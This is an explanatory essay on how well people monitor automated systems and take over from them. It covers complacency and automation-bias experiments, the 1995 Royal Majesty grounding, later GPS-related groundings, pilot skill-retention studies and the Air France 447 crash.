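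The gaps between these changes ranged from 8 to 92 seconds, and participants reacted more slowly after longer gaps. If the researchers recorded times in seconds, as the size of their estimates suggests, reactions were about a quarter of a second slower after the longest gap than after the shortest. Accuracy stayed at around 90% whatever the gap, and responses did not slow as the session went on. This agrees fairly well with the 1993 result that people monitor competently when they have no competing work. However, Ficarella and colleagues left out trials with no answer, about one in ten by their account. Some of those may have been complete misses, which the 1993 experiments were designed to count.

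After a long wait, participants moved their eyes less and rested them longer on each point than in the other condition, which the researchers interpreted as disengagement from the task. Participants also blinked more often and for longer as the session went on, which the researchers took as a sign of falling alertness. Their eyes also seemed to narrow, but that result became uncertain once the analysis accounted for differences between individuals.

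The study gives little support yet for using such signs to warn operators in a cockpit or control room when their attention has wandered. A statistical classifier using the eye movements just before a change correctly predicted whether a participant would respond slowly or quickly at most 56% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Ficarella and colleagues call for tests with more people and with pilots in simulators.

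### Returning the task to the operator

In 1983, Bainbridge suggested that operators control a process by hand for a short time in each shift. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996), in *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems*, tested a similar idea with the engine gauges. Participants completed three 30-minute sessions. In the middle of the second, some of them took over the gauges for ten minutes before the automated routine resumed.

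The experiment compared two ways of deciding who should take over. In one group, everybody took over, on the assumption that their attention would have faded by then. In another, only people who had been detecting too few failures took over. A control group kept the automation throughout. All groups detected few failures in the first 40 minutes. After the ten minutes of manual work, both groups that used manual control detected significantly more failures than the control group.

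Morrison includes an early account of an experiment with the same design, with 18 participants. They detected an average of about 35% of failures before the change. In the first ten minutes after the routine resumed, the two groups with a manual period detected about 60% of its failures, compared with roughly 30% in the control group. The advantage shrank over the next half-hour. Pilots also monitored better after a manual period.

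The same laboratory gave another group two manual periods, half an hour apart, to see whether the benefit could last. The group's detection was significantly better over the rest of the experiment than before the first period. The researchers suggested that an organisation could schedule manual work according to the level of detection it needed, with more frequent periods for a higher level. They saw this as a way to keep up monitoring indefinitely, but their experiment lasted only a couple of hours, so they could not tell what would happen over months.

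Switching control too often may also worsen performance, because a pilot who has to keep working out whether the computer is steering has less attention for the aircraft. In a related experiment, participants could hand the steering to the computer for two minutes at a time, and they did so three to ten times in 20 minutes. In other sessions, the computer controlled the switching, using the timing from the participants' own sessions. In the preliminary results, performance worsened as the number of switches rose, but it worsened less when participants controlled the switching themselves.

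The ten-minute return to manual control improved detection, but the experiments do not show why. Working by hand may have renewed participants' skill at reading the gauges. It may also have reminded them how often engines malfunctioned, which they would underestimate if they had been missing most of the failures. Or the change of activity may have made them more alert. A report of recent failures might be as useful as a manual period if the reminder caused the improvement, but it would not help if practice did.

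The experiments also measured a simple skill, since recognising a malfunction in this simulation calls for a standard response and almost no diagnosis. This corresponds only to noticing the problem in the waterworks example, and neither experiment tested the later steps.

### Training with an aid that fails

Letting people see the machine fail before the failure matters can also change how they monitor it. In *Misuse of automated decision aids* (2008), Bahner, Hüper and Manzey asked 24 people to run a simulated process plant with a computer aid that diagnosed faults and recommended what to do. During training, one group encountered cases in which the aid was wrong, while the other group was only told that it could be.

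In the simulation, the researchers could specify which readings a person had to look up to verify each diagnosis, so they could measure checking directly, without waiting for someone to make a mistake. People who had experienced failures looked up more of the necessary readings than people who had only heard about them, but neither group verified the aid's diagnoses completely.

The training also did not guarantee that participants would avoid errors of commission, in which a person acts on a wrong recommendation. Poor checking raises the risk of these errors, which occurred mainly among participants who had checked least, but some people who checked too little still avoided them. With 24 participants, the experiment was too small to establish how much the training reduced these errors.

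A later experiment found a more specific weakness. In *Experience of automation failures in training* (2016), Sauer, Chavaillaz and Wastell trained 45 people for three and a half hours, each with one of three aids. One aid was fully reliable, one sometimes gave the wrong diagnosis, and one sometimes missed faults. A week later, all the participants used an aid that failed in both ways.

People who had trained with the aid that missed faults were very likely to follow a wrong diagnosis. They had learned that the aid could fail to warn them, but not that its answers could be false. The groups also came out of training with different levels of trust in the aid, but these differences disappeared during the test. Both results are a problem for periodic review that uses planted failures. A drill may teach people to look only for the kind of failure it includes, and any change in their trust may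 not last once they return to ordinary work.

Planted failures can still be useful. Operators who have never seen a system fail can judge it only by its good record, and direct experience of failure did make the people in the 2008 study check more, much as a visible software failure can renew scrutiny among developers. Someone who oversees a diagnostic aid needs to practise with both missing warnings and plausible wrong answers, because the two call for different checks. The operator has to look at the plant unprompted to find a missing warning, and has to compare an answer with readings that might contradict it to find out that it is wrong.

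### Seeing the data without understanding it

An operator may look at the right readings and still be unable to take over. Endsley and Kiris (1995), in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, studied this with a navigation task in which participants made decisions with different amounts of help from an expert system, a program that applies specialists' rules to a problem. In some conditions the system only advised them, and in the most automated one it decided by itself. The system then failed, and participants had to make the decisions alone.

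People with lower situation awareness took longer to decide after the failure. Participants who had kept more control tended to lose less awareness. The loss was mainly in understanding what the information meant for the task. Under full automation, participants could still report the basic facts about as well as people who had done the work by hand.

In the engine experiments, a person who had not looked at a gauge lacked information that an alarm or a reminder can supply. The participants in the navigation study had the information but had done less with it. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause was the change from active to passive processing. Choosing a route requires a person to compare the alternatives and work out their consequences, but a person watching a program choose can take in each fact without relating it to the others.

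Slides by SA Technologies, Endsley's company, mention the Airbus A320 that crashed during its approach to Strasbourg in 1992. The crew may have entered a descent of 3,300 feet per minute when they intended an angle of 3.3 degrees. A pilot could read the figure correctly and still misunderstand how steeply the aircraft would descend.

If passive processing causes the loss, making people look more often will not fully repair it, and they will need to make some of the decisions. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) explored that possibility by dividing a control task between person and computer in many ways. Automating the actions helped performance in normal conditions, but people who no longer carried them out recovered less well when the automation failed.

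Less expectedly, participants had a lower workload and better situation awareness when the system chose between options for them, presumably because they had more attention left for what was happening. So how much people understand depends on which part of the job they keep as well as on how much is automated. A later meta-analysis examined the relationship between the amount of automation and understanding across many experiments. Operators who carry out the actions themselves keep the practice they need to take over, even if a computer has made some of the choices.

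### Whether complacency is a mistake

In *Attention and complacency* (2000), Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki objected to the way researchers used the word "complacency", arguing that a missed failure does not show that the operator monitored badly. Nobody can watch several instruments at once, so some events will occur between looks. If a warning stays on the screen for ten seconds and the best plan is to look at that part of the screen every 20 seconds, even a perfect operator will miss about half the warnings. Researchers can call somebody complacent only after working out how often that person should have looked.

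Sidney Dekker and Erik Hollnagel argued more broadly in *Human factors and folk models* (2004) that complacency is an everyday label that looks like a scientific explanation. An investigator who says that a crew missed a failure because they were complacent explains nothing if the only evidence of complacency is that they missed it. Merritt and colleagues also find it somewhat circular to infer complacency from an error alone.

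The charge of circularity can be answered, because eye tracking and the look-ups in the 2008 training study measure checking independently of whether anybody made an error. Both show that people who miss failures tend to have checked less. The attentional account also makes a testable prediction that the effect should weaken when people have no competing work, and in the 1993 experiments the effect disappeared under that condition.

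Moray and Inagaki's point is harder to answer, because the look-ups show whether people gathered enough information to verify a diagnosis, but not whether verifying every diagnosis was worth the time. Parasuraman and Manzey accepted that moving attention away from a very reliable system may be rational, and Sterz and colleagues said the same of people who oversee AI. If so, some of what experimenters recorded as complacency was a sensible use of limited attention that turned out badly.

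A small calculation, with invented numbers, shows how this can happen. Suppose that a check costs 1, a failure costs 5,000, and the system fails once in 10,000 cases. Even if a check always catches a failure and prevents all the harm, it saves on average only:

5,000 ÷ 10,000 = 0.5

The burden of the check is twice its expected benefit, so an operator who stopped checking in the original example would not be complacent. The two would be equal if the system failed once in 5,000 cases. The system in the example would still fail eventually, and an investigator who looked only at that case would see an operator who had not checked.

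The operator has to know the failure rate, however, and a good record says less about it than people might think. Suppose that somebody has checked 3,000 cases and found no failures. A system that fails once in 1,000 cases would produce such a run about 5% of the time:

0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

At that failure rate each check would save 5, so checking would be well worthwhile. To rule out a rate of one in 5,000 with the same confidence, the operator would need a run of about 15,000 cases without a failure, all of them cases in which somebody would have noticed one. An operator who stops checking after a few hundred successes may be making the right decision, but doesn't yet have the evidence for it. Unchecked cases don't add to that evidence unless their failures are noticed some other way.

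The sum also leaves out the understanding that checking maintains. Suppose that in 10,000 cases there is, on average, also one obvious emergency, which costs 5,000 unless the operator takes over correctly. An operator who never checks manages this 50% of the time, and one who checks every twentieth case manages it 60% of the time. The 500 checks cost 500. They catch one in 20 of the hidden failures, which saves 250 on average, and the better chance in the emergency saves another 500:

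250 + 0.1 × 5,000 = 750

Checking one case in 20 is now worthwhile, although each check still costs more than it saves by catching failures. Checking every case would cost 10,000 and save at most 7,500, with 5,000 from catching every hidden failure and 2,500 from raising the operator's success rate in the emergency from 50% to 100%. This is the best economic argument for periodic review over constant monitoring. A small number of checks is justified because it helps maintain the operator's competence, and most of the checks' value would not appear in a count of the errors they found.

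The conclusion depends on the assumed improvement in noticing from 50% to 60%. The engine-gauge experiments make some improvement plausible, at least for the next half-hour, but their participants took over the whole task for ten minutes rather than checking every twentieth case. The navigation study suggests that a check would do more good if the operator worked out an answer before looking at the system's. An operator who glances at the output and approves it spends time on the check but gets no practice in deciding what to do without the system.

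## The grounding of the cruise ship Royal Majesty in 1995

The officers of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* checked their automated system regularly on the way from Bermuda to Boston in June 1995. Every hour they marked the ship's position on a chart, and the marks were all on the planned route. At 22:25 on 10 June, in clear weather and a calm sea, the ship ran aground on a shoal about 10 nautical miles east of Nantucket Island, Massachusetts. The officers had thought they were about 17 miles away, in the shipping lanes further east.

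None of the 1,509 people on board was hurt. *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997), the report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), puts the damage and lost revenue at about $7 million. Because the accident happened in international waters, the NTSB took part in a Coast Guard inquiry and could not summon witnesses itself. Much of its account therefore rests on what the officers told that inquiry.

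### How the ship left its course

The ship had two separate radio receivers for finding its position, a GPS receiver that used satellites and a Loran-C receiver that used stations on land. The autopilot could take positions from only one at a time, and the crew normally chose GPS. The autopilot then steered along a programmed route and corrected for wind and current.

The ship left the pier at 12:03 on 9 June. Within an hour, the cable from the GPS antenna had come loose at its connection. The cable ran unprotected across the roof of the bridge, where people could trip over it, but investigators could not determine what had pulled it loose. Without satellite signals, the receiver switched to dead reckoning, which estimates a new position from the last known one using heading and speed. These estimates did not account for sideways drift from wind and current. An east-northeasterly wind pushed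 the ship about 17 miles off its route over some 33½ hours, or roughly half a mile an hour.

The receiver marked its data as invalid, but the autopilot did not read that mark. Raytheon, which made the receiver, assumed that other equipment would check for it. STN Atlas, which made the autopilot, expected a GPS receiver that had lost its satellite signal to send blank fields or a position that had stopped changing. The industry's data standard had no way for a receiver to signal that it was using dead reckoning. The NTSB still thought that STN Atlas should have programmed the autopilot to recognise the mark.

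To catch bad positions, the autopilot compared the GPS position with its own dead-reckoning estimate and sounded a loud alarm if the two differed by more than 200 metres. Once the GPS receiver was also using dead reckoning, both estimates came from the same compass and speed sensor, so they matched and the alarm did not sound. A medication reminder has the same weakness if the program that checks it uses the same clock.

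### What the hourly fixes could detect

The captain required the officers to take a fix, meaning to establish the ship's position and mark it on a chart, every hour. A company circular told them to check the position at least every 30 minutes but did not say how. The officers copied the coordinates from the GPS receiver, which the autopilot was also using to steer. The autopilot kept the GPS position on the route, so the marks fell on the route however far the ship had drifted.

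The fixes would have shown if the autopilot had stopped following the route, but they could not reveal an error in the GPS position. Checking more often helps people find an error sooner only if the check can detect it, and detecting this error required a check independent of the GPS.

A calculation with invented numbers shows the difference. Suppose an officer thinks there is a 1% chance that the GPS is wrong by several miles. A GPS fix falls on the planned route 99% of the time if the GPS is right, and also 99% of the time if it is wrong, because the autopilot steers by it. After a fix on the route, the chance of an error is:

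0.01 × 0.99 ÷ (0.01 × 0.99 + 0.99 × 0.99) = 0.01

It is still 1%, and thirty more such fixes would leave it there. Now suppose the officer compares the GPS with Loran-C, and the two agree 95% of the time when the GPS is right but only 2% of the time when it is wrong. If they agree, the chance of an error falls to about one in 5,000:

0.01 × 0.02 ÷ (0.01 × 0.02 + 0.99 × 0.95) ≈ 0.0002

If they disagree, it rises to about 17%:

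0.01 × 0.98 ÷ (0.01 × 0.98 + 0.99 × 0.05) ≈ 0.17

A disagreement between the GPS and Loran-C is a good reason to consult a third source, but it doesn't prove the GPS is wrong, since the Loran-C may be wrong instead. If a radar bearing on land, with the same error rates, also contradicted the GPS, the chance of a GPS error would be about 80%.

During the voyage, comparing the two receivers would have shown a larger error with every hour. If the error grew at a steady half a mile an hour, the ship would have been about 2 miles off its route after four hours, 6 miles after twelve and nearly 12 miles by noon the next day. The navigator, one of the three officers who took turns on watch, expected the receivers to agree within a mile near Bermuda and within about 500 metres near the American coast. One careful comparison in each four-hour watch would probably have revealed the problem on the first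 evening, when the ship was still hundreds of miles from Nantucket.

The argument that an operator may sensibly skip checks on a reliable system depends on how much work a check takes. Taking some of the hourly fixes from Loran-C would have added almost none, because the GPS and Loran-C receivers were both within easy reach of an officer working on the chart.

The testimony about whether the officers checked the GPS against the Loran-C is contradictory. The navigator said he frequently looked at the Loran-C. The chief officer said he compared the two receivers at 17:00 and 18:00 on the last day and found them about a mile apart, although the ship must have been about 14 miles off its route by then. Loran-C gave the correct position after the grounding, and investigators found no sign that it had malfunctioned earlier. The NTSB concluded that the officers had not been deliberately cross-checking.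 The second officer, who had the last watch, said he regarded Loran-C as a backup in case the GPS failed, but such a backup helps only if someone notices the failure.

### The other missed chances

When the GPS receiver switched to dead reckoning, it displayed "SOL" and "DR", short for "solution" and "dead reckoning", in very small letters and chirped like a wristwatch for one second. But the receiver was in the chart room, behind the officers' usual seats, and the installer had not connected the louder external alarm it was designed to operate. The officers knew what the letters meant and had seen them during earlier brief losses of signal, which may have taught them to pay little attention. They read the coordinates from this display every hour, and all of them said they had not noticed the letters.

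An echo sounder measured the depth of water under the ship. Its alarm was normally set to go off at less than 3 metres, but somebody had left it at zero, the setting for use in harbour. If it had been set to 3 metres, the alarm might have warned the officers as much as 40 minutes before the grounding.

Buoys could have given a fully independent check of the ship's position. The master asked the chief officer several times about the first buoy in the Boston lanes. At about 18:45 the chief officer saw an object on the radar where he expected that buoy to be. The setting sun's glare kept him from confirming it by eye, and he didn't think he needed to, since the GPS showed the ship on its route. The object was probably a different buoy, about 15 miles from the one he expected. He told the master they had passed the right one.

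The second officer never saw the next buoy but told the master that he had. He later explained that he had "checked the GPS and was on track" and that perhaps the radar had not picked it up. The master's question should have tested the GPS against the outside world, but in both cases the answer he received depended on the GPS. Satisfied by these reports and by the map display, the master did not look at the Loran-C himself.

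From about 20:30 the lookouts reported a yellow light, then several high red lights, and finally blue and white water directly ahead. The red lights were on radio towers on Nantucket, which ships in the lanes could not normally see. The second officer acknowledged each report but did nothing. His radar covered only 6 miles, so it did not show the island. Two nearby fishing crews recognised that a cruise ship was in the wrong place and radioed it, but nobody answered. The NTSB found the lack of response reasonable because the calls did not sound urgent and gave a position about 17 miles from where the second officer believed he was.

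At about 22:20 the ship swerved unexpectedly. The second officer immediately switched off the autopilot and steered by hand, but he still didn't know where the ship was. The master ran to the bridge, turned on the second radar, set to a 12-mile range, and saw Nantucket less than 10 miles away. He checked the position and ordered a hard right turn, but the ship ran aground before the helmsman could respond. The second officer had disengaged the autopilot in moments, but choosing a better course required the ship's true position, which the officers could have obtained at any time since the previous afternoon.

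### Officers, equipment and company

The NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (1997), a letter to the owner, Majesty Cruise Line, repeats the finding on probable cause. The finding begins with the officers' overreliance on the automated bridge and the company's failure to train them adequately. The full report also lists faults in the system's design and operating procedures, and the second officer's failure to act on several signs that the ship was off course. The NTSB cited weak international standards for training and equipment as contributing factors.

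The officers' training was limited. The second officer had joined the ship on 1 May and spent three weeks learning from colleagues, but was not examined on what he had understood. Because he learned during routine voyages, he probably had little experience of malfunctions. STN Atlas sold classroom and simulator courses, but the cruise company had not bought any and no international rule required it to. Neither the master nor any of the three watch officers had previously served on a ship with an integrated bridge.

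STN Atlas warned in its manual that a navigator might lose interest in overseeing a system that never failed, and proposed that a later generation of equipment should supervise the navigation automatically. The position-fix alarm already did a small part of that supervision, and the officers had come to depend on it.

According to the NTSB, a better-designed bridge system would probably have prevented the grounding, and the chief and second officers could also have prevented it by keeping a good watch. It is hard to blame the equipment for the second officer's false report about the buoy. However, all the bridge officers took fixes the same way, and the master accepted it. A more honest second officer might have saved the ship that night, but the hourly fixes would have been no better at revealing a navigation error on the next voyage.

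The NTSB recommended that the company provide initial and recurrent training, periodically review its officers' performance, and make sure that they used landmarks, depth soundings and more than one source of position. It recommended that manufacturers build systems that compare several independent receivers, and alarms that continue until somebody silences them. It also wanted international rules requiring an independent authority to inspect such bridges at installation and periodically afterwards.

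### Later accidents and guidance

Crews can also rely on a single source without electronics. In 1998 the cruise ship *Monarch of the Seas* hit a reef off St. Maarten after its crew fixed their position by a single buoy. Somebody had moved the buoy, and the crew had not updated their charts, according to Professional Mariner's *Crew of cruise ship that hit reef faulted for failing to update charts*.

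A much more similar accident happened in October 2023, when the ferry *Marco Polo* ran aground off southern Sweden. *MARCO POLO* (2025), the report of the Swedish Accident Investigation Authority (SHK), traces the problem to a GPS receiver with outdated software, whose date jumped back to 2004 at two in the morning. The electronic chart switched to dead reckoning, and over the next three hours the ferry drifted west of its route. A second GPS receiver worked correctly throughout. The crew had not plotted positions on the paper charts that were their required backup, and the echo sounder was off.

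This time, alarms sounded repeatedly for ten minutes on several systems, and the crew acknowledged them all. But the watch was changing, and the officer going off duty assumed that his replacement knew what had failed, when the replacement thought the problem affected only one radar. Alarms that require a response can make people notice a fault, but people may still not understand what is wrong.

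Because of the false position, an attempt to redirect the ferry also led to a second accident. At 05:13 it scraped over a shoal, and the crew did not realise what had caused the vibrations. The master looked at the electronic chart, which showed the ferry on its route, and ordered a new heading towards the harbour. The Nautical Institute's *One grounding not enough to warrant attention* notes that nobody on the bridge had checked the position with other instruments. Eleven minutes after the first impact, the ferry ran hard aground. About an hour later, a rescue coordinator on shore looked at its track, which came from the working receiver, and told the master that he appeared to be on a shoal. The master replied that his chart showed water 30 metres deep. The groundings caused a large spill of heavy fuel oil.

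SHK concluded that the cause was inadequate procedures for navigating safely after the loss of GPS, and that reliance on a single method contributed. It attributed both to poor training. These findings are very similar to those from 1997.

Another ship avoided grounding on Australia's Great Barrier Reef because its pilot noticed a navigation light, which did not depend on GPS. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau's *Pilotage competency assurance safety recommendation after near grounding in Great Barrier Reef* describes how one of three GPS units began sending wrong positions to the ship's displays. The pilot and crew relied on GPS alone until they were within 200 metres of a reef that ships normally pass at about 1,500 metres. The pilot then saw that the light was red, the warning colour, and turned the ship away.

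Some organisations have added periodic reviews. Marine Link's *Pilot Vessel Grounding Linked to Ineffective Use of Electronics* (2026) reports that the port at Bluff, New Zealand, introduced proficiency assessments every six months after a pilot boat hit rocks there in December 2024. That accident followed an excessive turn rather than a GPS fault, but the port had previously had no formal way to check that everyday navigation still followed good practice. Such an assessment would have caught the habit of the *Royal Majesty*'s crew only if the assessor had asked where the position fixes came from.

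Deliberate interference has since made wrong satellite positions more common. In March 2026 it disrupted navigation on about 1,000 ships in the Persian Gulf and the Gulf of Oman, according to UT Austin Radionavigation Laboratory's *Hundreds of Ships in Middle East Struggle Against GNSS Interference* (2026). *GNSS disruption at sea*, guidance from the shipping insurer UK P&I Club, warns that incorrect data may still look credible and recommends radar ranges, visual fixes and depth readings. If the initial chance of a GPS error in the earlier calculation were 10% instead of 1%, a single disagreement with an independent source would raise it to nearly 70%, while another fix from the same GPS would leave it at 10%.

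## Airline pilots: manual skill, reasoning and recurrent training

The second officer of the *Royal Majesty* learned to use the ship's automated bridge from colleagues, and nobody examined him on it. Airline pilots train and take tests in simulators throughout their careers, so they provide better evidence of whether periodic review keeps people able to take over.

Pilots can switch off the automation in an airliner one system at a time. The autopilot moves the controls, and the autothrottle sets the engine power. The flight director calculates the pitch and bank the aircraft needs and displays them, so a pilot flying by hand only has to follow the display. The flight management computer stores the route and guides the aircraft from waypoint to waypoint. An alerting system monitors the engines and instruments and displays a message when it detects a fault.

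### A false fire warning and what pilots remembered

In *Automation Bias* (1998), Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had professional pilots fly a simulator in which some of the automation failed. In one test, the alerting system falsely reported an engine fire. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) reports that the researchers had reminded the pilots of five other signs that a real fire would have produced. Pilots shut down the engine anyway, although they later said the message alone was not enough.

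Mosier (2009) recounts in *Searching for coherence in a correspondence world* that the pilots justified the shutdown by several other signs they "remembered" confirming the fire. None of those signs had been present. The researchers called this phantom memory.

Researchers supplied the false entry in the experiments with altered word lists, but here the pilots' memory filled in the false details from their knowledge of what a fire should look like. We can't tell from the experiment whether they believed they saw the signs when they shut down the engine or reconstructed them when asked for reasons. Either way, a pilot who sincerely reports having checked a warning may not have done so, which makes a crew's own account poor evidence of how well it monitors.

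Mosier, Skitka and colleagues varied how accountable they held the pilots for their performance, and this made no significant difference. Pilots who said they felt accountable did verify the automation more often and made fewer errors. But they may have been more conscientious to begin with, so the finding doesn't show that an airline could produce the same behaviour by demanding it.

*Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes experiments that tested other remedies on students. The students steered a simulated aircraft, watched gauges and responded to waypoints on a map. A computer aid announced most events, but it missed six out of 100 and gave a wrong instruction on six others. The researchers told the students that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges and map were always right.

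In the first experiment, with 80 students, those with the aid missed an average of 2.4 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.2 among those without it. They also followed 3.9 of the six wrong instructions. Yet on average they underestimated the aid, thinking it was right about 82% of the time when it was right 94% of the time. They relied on it more than their own opinion of it justified, so lowering people's trust may not be enough to make them check.

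The second experiment, with 144 students working alone or in pairs, compared ways of reducing these errors. Adding a second crew member made no difference, and neither did displaying the word "Verify" with each instruction. Students told that they must verify every instruction did not do significantly better than those told only that they could. Explaining the two kinds of error and how people come to make them cut the average number of wrong instructions followed from 3.8 to 2.6, but did not reduce the number of missed events. A parallel study at NASA found that professional pilots also made these errors in two-person crews.

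### Which skills last

Pilots who reject a false warning still have to fly the aircraft, and those who distrust the automation in general may have to fly without its help. Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested how well pilots could do this. They recruited 16 working Boeing 747-400 pilots from US airlines, seven captains and nine first officers, who averaged nearly 18,000 flying hours. Each spent about five hours in a full simulator with a second pilot who carried out routine requests but offered no advice. The scenarios used Memphis, an airport where most of the 16 had never flown.

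The researchers built on a 1971 experiment in which Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer trained people to fly on instruments and tested them again after four months without flying. They kept most of their hand-eye skill in scanning instruments and moving the controls, but their cognitive skills, such as recalling procedures, picturing the aircraft's position and recognising faults, deteriorated significantly. US rules reflect the difference. A pilot can go almost two years without flying and still fly by sight without passengers, but the limit for flying on instruments is six months.

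Many airline pilots who use automation still have some chance to practise flying by hand. Of the 16 pilots, 11 said they at least sometimes flew with the autopilot off and the flight director on. Only two ever turned off both to maintain their skills, and none practised navigating without the flight management computer.

To test hand-eye skill, Casner and colleagues had the pilots fly similar routes with less and less automation. During the arrival, pilots strayed more than 300 feet from an assigned altitude on 2% of assignments with the autopilot on, and on 10% when they flew by hand, with or without the flight director. They missed assigned speeds by more than 10 knots on 8% of assignments with the autopilot, 23% by hand with the flight director and 15% by hand without it. None of these differences was statistically significant.

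During a missed approach, when a crew abandons a landing and climbs away, pilots did worst with partial automation. They missed the assigned speed on 12 of 32 occasions when they flew by hand with the flight director and autothrottle, but on two of 32 with the flight director off. The researchers had noticed missed speeds during the arrival too, and suspected pilots did not fully understand how the autothrottle behaves without the autopilot. An airline that wants pilots to fly by hand therefore has to decide which systems they should leave on. Most of the pilots reported that their manual practice consisted of following a flight director, but Casner and colleagues thought this probably does not keep instrument scanning sharp.

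The pilots had more trouble when they had to navigate. Without the flight management computer, they used VORs, radio beacons on the ground that pilots must tune one after another during the flight. All but one tuned the first beacon correctly, and all but one reached it, so they had not forgotten how to work the equipment. But four of the 16 then failed to set the final approach course printed on their chart, seven misjudged the point at which to abandon the landing, three descended below the minimum altitude, and six flew the wrong heading afterwards. Four read out an altitude from the chart but did not descend to it. Only one pilot completed the whole sequence without any of these errors.

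Next, the researchers secretly disabled the alerting system and introduced three instrument faults. In the first two, the pilot's own altimeter or heading indicator was wrong, but other instruments in the cockpit were right. In the third, blocked sensors made every airspeed reading wrong.

| Pilots out of 16 who | Slow altimeter | Wrong heading indicator | Wrong airspeed everywhere |
|---|---|---|---|
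| said that something was wrong | 16 | 15 | 16 |
| checked other instruments | 11 | 10 | 15 |
| diagnosed the fault | 13 | 9 | 15 |
| left the assigned altitude or heading, or came close to a stall | 12 | 6 | 15 |

Almost all the pilots noticed a problem, but many did not look at a working instrument a short distance away. All five pilots who did not check another altimeter strayed from their altitude. When the airspeed readings were false, 15 pilots slowed the aircraft until the stick shaker, a device that vibrates the control column, warned them of an approaching stall. Half of them dealt with the problem after one or two warnings. The others had between four and 13 warnings.

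Casner and colleagues also asked the pilots, about every two minutes, whether they were thinking about the flight. The pilots reported unrelated thoughts 20% of the time when the flight management computer was guiding the aircraft and 5% of the time when it was not. Those who reported more unrelated thoughts tended to make more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56) and have more stall warnings in the airspeed test (0.76). The researchers suggest that pilots who let their minds drift while the computer navigates gradually lose the ability to do the work themselves.

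That explanation is plausible, but 16 pilots are too few to establish it. A standard 95% confidence interval for the first correlation runs from about 0.1 to 0.8. Another possible explanation is that pilots who were always weaker at navigation might also find it harder to follow what the computer is doing, and lose interest. The study also doesn't measure a decline directly, because nobody had tested these pilots before they moved to automated aircraft. Some studies of doctors, by contrast, have compared their performance before and after an AI tool arrived. *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* (Gouraud, Delorme and Berberian, 2017), a review of this research, also leaves open whether complacency leads to mind wandering or the reverse.

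The difference between manual skill and reasoning matters most when a pilot wants to redirect the aircraft. The pilot can turn off the autopilot with one press of a button and then hold the aircraft level using manual skill, which lasts. To choose a new course, the pilot needs to know the aircraft's position, the height of the ground ahead and the next step of the procedure. Casner told Inside Science that pilots flying without any automation have to build a picture of the flight, rely on it and keep updating it. Pilots who have watched a moving map for years have rarely had to do that. An airline's pilots could therefore all fly smoothly by hand while some would still turn the wrong way after disconnecting the autopilot.

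### Air France Flight 447

In some failures the automation switches itself off, so the crew doesn't get to decide whether to take over. On 1 June 2009, Air France Flight 447, an Airbus A330 with 228 people on board, was cruising at 35,000 feet over the Atlantic from Rio de Janeiro to Paris. The captain had gone to rest, leaving two co-pilots at the controls. The French investigation bureau, the BEA, described what followed in its 2012 final report.

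Ice crystals probably blocked the airspeed sensors, and the computers received conflicting readings. The autopilot disconnected, and then the automatic thrust control did too. The flight controls also switched to a mode that no longer prevented a stall. A wing stalls when it meets the air at too steep an angle and loses much of its lift. The pilot has to lower the nose to recover.

The co-pilot who was flying pulled the nose up. The aircraft climbed to nearly 38,000 feet and lost speed, and a stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds. Valid airspeed readings returned within about a minute, but by then the aircraft was stalling, and the co-pilot mostly kept the nose up. The captain came back about a minute and a half after the autopilot disconnected. None of the three pilots identified the stall. The aircraft fell into the sea 4 minutes and 23 seconds after the disconnection, and everyone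 on board died.

When the measured speed was very low during the fall, the computers treated the readings of the wing's angle as invalid, and the stall warning stopped although the aircraft was still deeply stalled. Lowering the nose was the correct action, but it could make the readings valid again and restart the warning, so it seemed to make things worse.

In the BEA's account, the accident began when the airspeed readings became inconsistent and the autopilot disconnected. The crew then made inappropriate control inputs, did not connect the loss of airspeed readings with the procedure for it, and did not recognise that the aircraft was approaching a stall or, later, that it had stalled. The BEA listed the pilots' lack of training in high-altitude manual handling and in the unreliable-airspeed procedure among the contributing factors. It also criticised the lack of a clear cockpit display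 showing that the airspeeds disagreed, and thought the flight director might have led the crew to believe their inputs were correct.

The BEA therefore blamed parts of the automation's design, and training that had not prepared pilots for its sudden loss. It did not find that years of using the autopilot had eroded these pilots' skill, although people who cite the accident often assume this. The co-pilots had had little chance to learn manual flying at high altitude, so they had little of that skill to lose. Crews on other flights had lost their airspeed readings in cruise and landed safely, so the failure did not make a crash inevitable.

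The pilots in the experiment by Casner and colleagues faced a fault similar to the Air France crew's. At the first stall warning, 14 of the 16 lowered the nose, which the Air France crew did not do effectively, although only five also added thrust. But the pilots in the experiment knew they were in a simulator study and could not be hurt.

### What regulators ask for and what checks measure

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) responded to concern about manual skill mainly with advice. In a January 2013 safety alert, it told airlines that flight data showed an increase in manual handling errors and encouraged them to let pilots fly by hand when conditions were suitable. A second alert in 2017 recommended that airlines make sure pilots develop and maintain this skill, in training and on ordinary flights. Advisory Circular 120-123, issued in 2022, covers the broader subject of flightpath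 management, which means planning, controlling and monitoring the aircraft's path, speed and height, whether a person or the autopilot is flying.

The broader aim fits the evidence better, because the pilots in the 2014 study needed practice in keeping track of the flight more than in handling the controls. But the alerts and the circular are recommendations, and they set no minimum number of hours or approaches flown by hand. In 2016 the US Transportation Department's Inspector General found that the FAA was poorly placed to determine how often airline pilots flew manually and lacked an adequate process for assessing how well pilots monitored automation.

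A rule the FAA adopted in 2013 requires US airlines to give pilots simulator practice in recovering from full stalls and other upsets, and in flying by hand without reliable airspeed readings. Airlines had until March 2019 to comply with this part of the rule. These situations are close to the ones the Air France crew had not trained for.

Captains at US airlines traditionally take a proficiency check at least once a year, with another check or a training session in between. The check includes an engine failure during take-off, a rejected take-off, several kinds of approach and a missed approach. Pilots know the list in advance. Many large airlines use an alternative programme that tests crews during a realistic simulated flight, which leaves more room for judgement. Nuclear reactor operators face simulator examinations comparable to the proficiency check.

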